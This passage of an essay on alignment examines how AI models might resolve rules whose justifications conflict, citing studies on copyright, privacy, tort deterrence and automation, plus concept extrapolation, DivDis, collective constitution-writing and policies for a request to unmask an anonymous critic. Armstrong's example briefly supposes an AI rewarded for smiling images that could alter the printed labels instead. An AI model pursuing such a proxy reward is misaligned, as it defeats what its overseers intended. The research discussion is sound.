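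The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. Mandel's *What Is IP For?* compared the views of the public with those of intellectual property lawyers. According to the patent law blog Patently-O, the great majority of the lawyers said the law's purpose is to provide incentives, while laypeople more often said it is to prevent plagiarism. Laypeople also did barely better than guessing on a basic test of the law. A developer who trained a model on lawyers' explanations would be choosing the lawyers' justification over the public's.

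Laypeople also disagree among themselves. In a survey of 1,719 American adults, *The Public Perception of Intellectual Property* (Mandel, 2015) found that views differed by income, age, education, politics and gender. An average could hide that one group cares mostly about credit and another about income.

### Privacy and accidents

Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum used vignettes to check conventional privacy surveys in *Measuring Privacy* (2016). Such surveys often sort people by how worried they are about privacy in general, or ask how sensitive they consider various kinds of information. Their vignettes specified who would receive a piece of information and what they would use it for. These details strongly influenced whether people found a use acceptable, and even people who counted as unconcerned about privacy on the general questions objected to many uses.

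This counts against the broad version of the consent justification, in which anyone may use a fact that someone has revealed. It does not count against a narrower version, in which people consent only to particular uses. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness, for example, has agreed to treatment and not to advertising. The study did not test the power justification, because it did not vary how many people a company could watch or how much watching them cost.

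The case of the employer who looks for applicants' anonymous accounts would make a better test. Researchers could vary whether applicants sign a permission form and whether the employer looks up one finalist or everyone who applies. The stories would have to say that nobody loses a job by refusing to sign.

For accidents, researchers have tested support for deterrence more directly. In *Intuitions About Penalties and Compensation in the Context of Tort Law* (1993), Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov described people harmed by a vaccine or a birth control pill and asked how much the manufacturer should pay as a penalty, separately from what the victim should receive. In one version, a higher penalty would lead companies to make safer products. In another, it would lead the company to stop making the product, leaving only less safe ones for sale. Most respondents set the same penalty in both.

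Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman got a similar result in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (2000). They gave people injury cases that differed only in how likely the wrongdoer was to be caught, and that likelihood did not affect the punitive damages people awarded. Substantial majorities also rejected official policies of raising penalties when detection was unlikely and lowering them when it was likely.

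These results are relevant to the case of the man with the ladder, where the company argues that making it pay would not make the roads safer. If people reason about driving systems as they did about vaccines, most would not accept that defense. But both studies are about penalties, and people can want to punish a company without believing that it owes a widow anything. So the results are better evidence that people don't endorse deterrence than that they endorse corrective justice.

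People may also reason differently when nobody acted wickedly. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, found that people set sentences by the seriousness of a crime and ignored how likely the offender was to commit another. The exception was an offender whose violence came from a brain tumor, whom people wanted to confine to prevent further harm. A driving system that fails to recognize a man with a ladder is more like the tumor case than like embezzlement, so people might care more about prevention than the punishment studies suggest.

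An experiment on driving systems could vary whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash and whether the repair was worth its cost. Every story could say that a public fund has already covered the widow's losses, so that the wish to help the victim's family doesn't affect the answers. Participants would then judge whether the company should have to reimburse the fund. People who follow corrective justice should respond to what an attentive driver would have done, and people who follow deterrence should respond to whether the repair was worth its cost. Someone who cares only about compensation would have no reason to prefer either answer.

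### Jobs that people would not give to machines

Many people who object to having a machine do a particular job may think that it would do the job badly, or that a machine should not do that job at all. As long as machines were worse than people at nearly everything, both objections led to the same conclusion. Friis and Riley (2025) separated them in *Performance or Principle*. They asked 2,357 American adults about occupations from a list of 940 and collected 23,570 ratings. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated each occupation once for AI as it was, and again for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost, so that poor performance was no longer a reason to object.

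The public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with existing AI and 58 percent with the better AI. People opposed automating about 12 percent however capable the AI was, because they found the idea morally repugnant. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and family therapists 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17. Administrative law judges, who decide disputes for government agencies, scored 5.62, so many people would probably object to an AI judge even if it made fewer mistakes than a human one.

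For most occupations, then, opposition seems to depend on how well the AI performs. The remaining 30 percent or so are harder to interpret, since people neither supported automating them nor ruled it out. People may have given some weight to both objections, or, when told to imagine a flawless AI accountant, say, they may still have doubted that one would be flawless in practice. Rating the same job twice could have had the opposite effect, because being asked again suggests to people that their answer should change.

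Friis and Riley asked about replacing workers, not about who counts as an employee or whether applicants may use a language model, but their method would suit the dispute over cover letters. Researchers could tell employers that a letter written by a model is accurate and predicts job performance as well as applicants' own letters used to, then ask whether they still object. Employers who do would have another reason to value the effort of writing a letter, such as fairness to applicants who wrote their own.

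### First verdicts and considered ones

Vignettes have several weaknesses. The cases that separate the justifications are unfamiliar because they arose only recently. A participant who has never thought about model training may answer by analogy with photocopying, then change their answer a week later after reading about a novelist who lost her income. Carlsmith and colleagues also acknowledge that a short story omits much of what people would know in a real case, and that students at one university may not be representative of other people.

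The way a question is framed can favor one justification. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people think about deterrence when they consider a type of crime in general and about desert when they consider one offender. Majorities rejected policies based on the chance of detection even though they were judging general policies, which is evidence against this suggestion. But some people liked laws designed to deter until they saw them applied, which supports it. Framing matters for a model because a developer writes general rules and the model then applies them to one user at a time.

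A verdict may also come from habit. Someone who has always seen drivers pay for hitting pedestrians may say the driving company should pay because that is what usually happens after a crash. If she thought about it, she might decide the old practice made sense only because staying attentive takes a driver so little effort. Her first verdict would then be evidence about the old cases, not about what she values. Training a model on 10,000 routine verdicts raises the same problem, except that a person can reconsider her verdict.

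In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gives special weight to *considered judgments*, which people make when they are calm, informed and not protecting their own interests. He describes how someone can go back and forth between her principles and her verdicts, revising whichever she is less sure of, until they fit together. On this view, a judgment someone makes after noticing that two justifications conflict should count for more than one she made before.

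To apply this, an interviewer could first collect a participant's verdicts on all four versions of the copyright story. Suppose the participant says copyright exists to protect authors' income but allows the model that halves their sales without repeating anything. The interviewer would point out the conflict, present the best argument for each side, and let her change either her verdict or her reason. She might now forbid the use, saying she had not realized how far sales would fall, or she might keep her verdict and conclude that income was never her main concern.

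Choice blindness is the most serious objection to this procedure. Half of the people in the park argued well for a view they had rejected minutes earlier, so a participant's fluent defense of her revised answer does not show that the answer is stable. Asking her to reconcile two statements may just lead her to defend whichever one the interviewer treats as hers. Giving people more time does not reliably make them attend to a rule's purpose either, since those who had to wait before judging the park and restaurant cases became more literal. But Hall and colleagues think their results show that deliberation and argument shape moral judgment more than theories based on gut feeling allow. If they are right, a first reaction is not a purer measure of what someone values, so there is less reason to prefer it.

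To check whether reflection has settled anything, researchers could remind half the participants of their verdict first and the other half of their stated reason first, and also reverse the order of the arguments. If each half keeps whatever it was reminded of first, the procedure has produced the result. If both halves move toward the same justification, still hold it two weeks later, and apply it correctly to a new case, such as news articles instead of novels, their considered judgments deserve more weight than their first ones. Researchers should publish both sets of verdicts, because people who weren't interviewed will judge the model by their first reactions.

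## What to do in a separating case when the answer is unknown or disputed

Researchers can survey people only about disputes they have already noticed, and a survey may just show that people disagree. A model in daily use will encounter both unnoticed and unresolved disputes, so its developer needs a way to recognize separating cases and a policy for what the model should do when nobody has settled the verdict.

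### Finding the dispute

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong studies what happens to a goal when the features that defined it stop occurring together. He proposes *concept extrapolation*, which means listing the ways the old concept could extend to the new conditions, then either asking people which one they meant or choosing an action that is acceptable under several of them.

In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI that earns a reward for images of smiling people. Every such image has the word "happy" printed on it, and every image of an unsmiling person has the word "sad." As long as the faces and words match, it makes no difference which of them earns the reward. Once the AI can change the words, showing a smiling face and showing the word "happy" become competing goals, and the AI should list both before pursuing either.

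Some concepts have several possible successors rather than a single obvious one. The old idea of temperature led both to the physical quantity defined by energy and entropy and to the study of how heat feels. Armstrong's favorite moral example is the claim that all men are created equal, which people eventually extended to votes for women, although its writers had not intended that. He doesn't think there is a true set of human values that would settle every such extension.

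The list of candidate justifications could be endless. Armstrong describes images of two digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the images by any single curve in either digit. New images narrow the list even if nobody labels them. If some show a zero above a one, the choice between top and bottom matters. New accidents could narrow the list for negligence law in the same way, by showing which of its possible justifications now lead to different verdicts.

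*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a training method that works in two similar steps. It is meant to prevent errors like one found with chest X-rays, where a program meant to detect collapsed lungs can instead learn to detect the drain that doctors insert to treat them. In the paper's simplest example, every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a program could sort the photographs by animal or by background.

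DivDis trains one network with several "heads" that each make their own prediction. Every head learns to label the training photographs correctly. Training also pushes the heads' predictions on new, unlabeled photographs toward independence by reducing their mutual information, the measure used earlier for the value of a survey question. Mutual information is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. Lee and colleagues chose this over simply rewarding disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer would still be using the same feature. Another training term keeps a head from giving every new photograph the same label.

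The program then picks the new photographs on which the heads differ most, a person labels them, and the head with the most correct answers is selected. One photograph of a cow in a desert could be enough to choose between a head that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background.

In one test, all the waterbirds in the training photographs were over water and all the landbirds over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 34.8 percent for a pair of networks trained separately. With four labels from the new photographs, it beat two other methods that had 128. On photographs of celebrities, DivDis reached only 55 percent on the hardest group, while another method reached 81 percent when the researchers tuned its settings using information about the groups.

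These were small classifiers from 2022, mostly for images, though one task used text. The same steps could help with legal verdicts. A developer could train several heads on routine negligence cases, add unlabeled descriptions of accidents involving driving systems, and see whether the heads disagree about the man with the ladder. But the developer would already need to have such descriptions, and the heads might disagree because of something irrelevant, such as the length of the description.

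A bigger obstacle is that someone has to supply the correct label. Anyone can see that a cow in a desert is a cow, but people dispute whether the company should pay the widow. DivDis can find where the candidate rules give different answers, but its last step requires someone who knows which answer is right.

When nobody knows which candidate goal is right, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture, such as adding the logarithms of the scores that each goal gives an action. If one action scores 10 under one goal and 1 under another, and a second action scores 5 under both, simple addition favors the first action, 11 to 10. Adding natural logarithms favors the second, about 3.2 to 2.3, because a very low score under either goal now counts heavily.

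Armstrong calls this mixture a placeholder and says it does not really work when the goals are directly opposed. "Liable" and "not liable" are directly opposed, so caution helps in a separating case only if the model can do something other than give either verdict.

### Collecting answers and reasons from many people

One person's label settles what is in a photograph but has little authority on a question of values, so several projects have asked large groups. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region, to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants voted "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries.

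Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. Each statement's score was the estimated probability of agreement in one group multiplied by the probability in the other:

score(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, which put the cutoff at 0.723. This was much stricter than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the method a kind of majority rule. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each. One with 95 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other would score only 0.57.

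A model trained on the public's principles did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions the researchers tested. But participants had voted on rules without giving reasons, and the scoring removed any rule the two groups disagreed about. If one group thought privacy was about consent and the other thought it was about power, the scoring would have removed both statements. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to make trade-offs between conflicting principles, and a separating case would need guidance on those trade-offs.

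In the study described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's model specification. Participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements mostly involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

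OpenAI drafted changes to its specification from this material in two ways. An automated method examined the disagreements, suggested changes, and kept the ones that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported the proposals. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example, that people would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent.

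Two people can rank four answers identically for different reasons, so a change chosen to match their rankings could leave it unclear which reason the change should serve. Participants' explanations could help identify the reason, but OpenAI focused on shared preferences and left disagreements for later research. Participants also judged each behavior in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

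The Habermas Machine uses language models to help people who disagree find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually with reasons. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading drafts. Members ranked those drafts and criticized the winner, and the system revised it.

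Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

The system collects reasons but selects statements by how many people endorse them. A statement like "companies should respect authors" might win because each member reads a different justification into it. Such agreement can be enough to pass a law, as Sunstein's endangered species example showed, but it gives a model little guidance in a separating case. Researchers could check for such agreement by asking members to apply the winning statement to a case where their justifications conflict.

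Reasons matter most in *moral graph elicitation*, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried with 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot asked each participant how an AI should respond to a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what they had paid attention to when making similar choices themselves. It summarized the answer on a "values card." One participant, for example, wanted to help the girl find wiser and more experienced people in her life.

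Participants then read short stories about someone who moved from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value.

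Women with experience of the decision most often described the value "Informed Autonomy." As more participants voted, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The method may therefore help persuade people of a reason that few of them know firsthand. That could matter in a dispute about anonymous critics, since most people have never been one.

However, GPT-4 wrote the stories and was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The people in the Swedish park argued for opinions they had never held after a much smaller nudge, so the storytelling may account for some of the agreement. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also left out the roughly 4 percent of conflicts that no third value could resolve, and they say their method can't settle questions that are basically about who wins and who loses.

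### Whether people have an answer to give

These methods are useful only if people have views to report or can form views worth acting on. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for doubt. On its theory, people mostly get their preferences from those around them, and which preference guides a choice depends on the situation.

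Someone planning a vacation might prefer the beach to the mountains when she thinks about her health, the mountains to a foreign city when she thinks about adventure, and the city to the beach when she thinks about learning. No single ranking fits all three choices. Similarly, a person might side with an anonymous critic when a question makes her think of her own boss, and against the critic when it makes her think of a rumor about herself. She would be constructing a preference each time, and a survey would record whichever preference its wording prompted.

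People may also have stable views but divide evenly. Leibo and colleagues point out that everyday conversation can make a division look worse than it is, because people usually mention only their first choice. Suppose half the public would most like to ban unlicensed training on books, would accept it if developers paid a fee, and would least like to allow it without a fee. The other half has the reverse order. A survey that asks only for first choices would find two opposing camps and no support for the fee. Full rankings, like those OpenAI and the Habermas Machine collect, would show that the fee is everyone's second choice.

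A third possibility is that people hold the rule as a *convention*, a pattern they repeat mainly because others do, such as saying "hello" when they answer the telephone. Leibo and colleagues describe a Jain ritual in which worshippers place a flower on an idol. The worshippers needed no reason to do this until researchers asked them why. Some then said it was to become purified like a flower, some said the scent made worship more pleasant, and others said it meant nothing and was just what Jain worshippers do.

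If people hold the rule about careless drivers because of precedent, the justification they give a researcher may have played no part in their verdicts. Precedent also offers little guidance on a driving system that no court has considered. To test whether people are following precedent, researchers could describe a country that has the opposite custom but is the same in every respect the justifications mention. A person whose verdict changes with the custom is following precedent.

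Rawls called the state in which someone's principles and considered judgments fit together *reflective equilibrium*. People can reach it by working out a new answer, which can still be better or worse depending on how well it fits their other judgments. Someone who has never thought about identifying anonymous critics probably has opinions about secret ballots, whistleblowers and poison-pen letters. An answer that fits all of these opinions has more support than one that fits only the case at hand.

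Armstrong similarly says that people built the idea of equality before the law from their conflicting feelings about fairness, rather than finding it ready-made in them, and that the idea has lasted. Klingefjord and colleagues also treat moral learning as a series of local improvements that needs no ultimate principle.

This reply is strongest against the worry that people construct their preferences. It helps less when people are evenly divided, since two people can start from different judgments, reason carefully, and settle on opposite answers. Someone who treats a rule as a convention might look for a reason behind it, find none, and keep it because it makes other people predictable. In such cases, people are making a considered but new choice about what the rule should be for, and a developer should not describe the result as what they had always meant.

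Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts, even though their members want different things. They don't expect reflection to make everyone agree. If they are right, a developer needs a fair procedure as well as better surveys.

### Four policies for one request

A warehouse worker uses an invented name to write posts on a public website accusing her manager of falsifying safety records. Her employer gives a model the posts and a list of 300 employees and asks which employee wrote the posts.

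The model's rule is "Use only information that people have made public." The consent justification allows this easy search but the power justification forbids it, as with the job applicant who had posted under an invented name. The table shows four policies the developer could choose.

| Policy | What the model does | Who gains | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the wording | Names the likely author | The employer | The critic, or a colleague named by mistake |
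| Follow the majority's justification | Depends on what most people endorse | People who hold the more common view | Everyone else, in every such case |
| Do only what every serious justification allows | Declines to name anyone, but helps look into the complaint | The critic | An employer with a good reason to know |
| Refer the choice to a person or legislature | Waits for a decision | Whoever can make a good case, and whoever benefits from delay | Whoever needs an answer soon |

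Following the wording is the easiest policy to check, and it treats all employers alike. But whoever wrote the rule was probably thinking of medical records and home addresses, so the result for the critic is largely an accident. If the rule had been "Never identify an anonymous person," the same policy would have protected her, but it would also have protected someone posting threats against coworkers.

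A developer that follows the majority can publish its survey and change the policy when opinion changes. But if 60 percent of people endorse the power justification, the model will refuse every such request, so the other 40 percent lose every time, rather than the six times in ten they would lose if the verdicts matched the split in opinion. When opinion is evenly split, chance decides which side the model takes, because a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The result also depends on whom the developer surveys, as it did with copyright, where lawyers and the public disagreed.

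The third policy is a version of Armstrong's caution, and the model can follow it here and still help. Without naming anyone, it can compare the posts with the safety records, help the employer reply, or suggest a confidential way to report problems. But the policy allows less as the list of justifications grows. If five justifications each allow 80 percent of disputed requests, independently of one another, all five together allow only about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Whoever decides which justifications are serious therefore has a great deal of power.

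Refusal is not always the cautious choice either. If the posts included a threat to bring a gun to work, concern for the other employees would require finding whoever wrote them, but the power justification would still forbid it, so no response would satisfy both.

American courts already have a procedure for making such choices. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that a company seeking to unmask an anonymous critic must try to notify the critic and produce evidence for its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the claim against the right to speak anonymously. A model could decline to name the warehouse worker and instead tell the employer about this procedure. She would then get a chance to object, which none of the other policies gives her.

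The drawback is time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how patients, doctors and other experts rewrote the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules won wide praise but took 20 years. A legislature might take just as long over anonymous critics, and the model has to do something in the meantime. Referring the choice to "a person" also achieves nothing if that person is the user, because the user is the employer and would approve its own request.

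A developer could save some time by referring one clear example of each dispute for a decision, instead of every request, much as DivDis may need only one label to choose between two heads. Whoever decides would have to state which justification they relied on, because the verdict alone would still fit several.

In the warehouse worker's case, the model should probably do only what every serious justification allows until a court or legislature decides. Once the employer knows her name, the harm can't be undone, but if the model refuses today, the employer can still learn the name later with a judge's approval. In the case of the shooting threat, waiting could cause irreversible harm, so the model should direct the employer to the police immediately.
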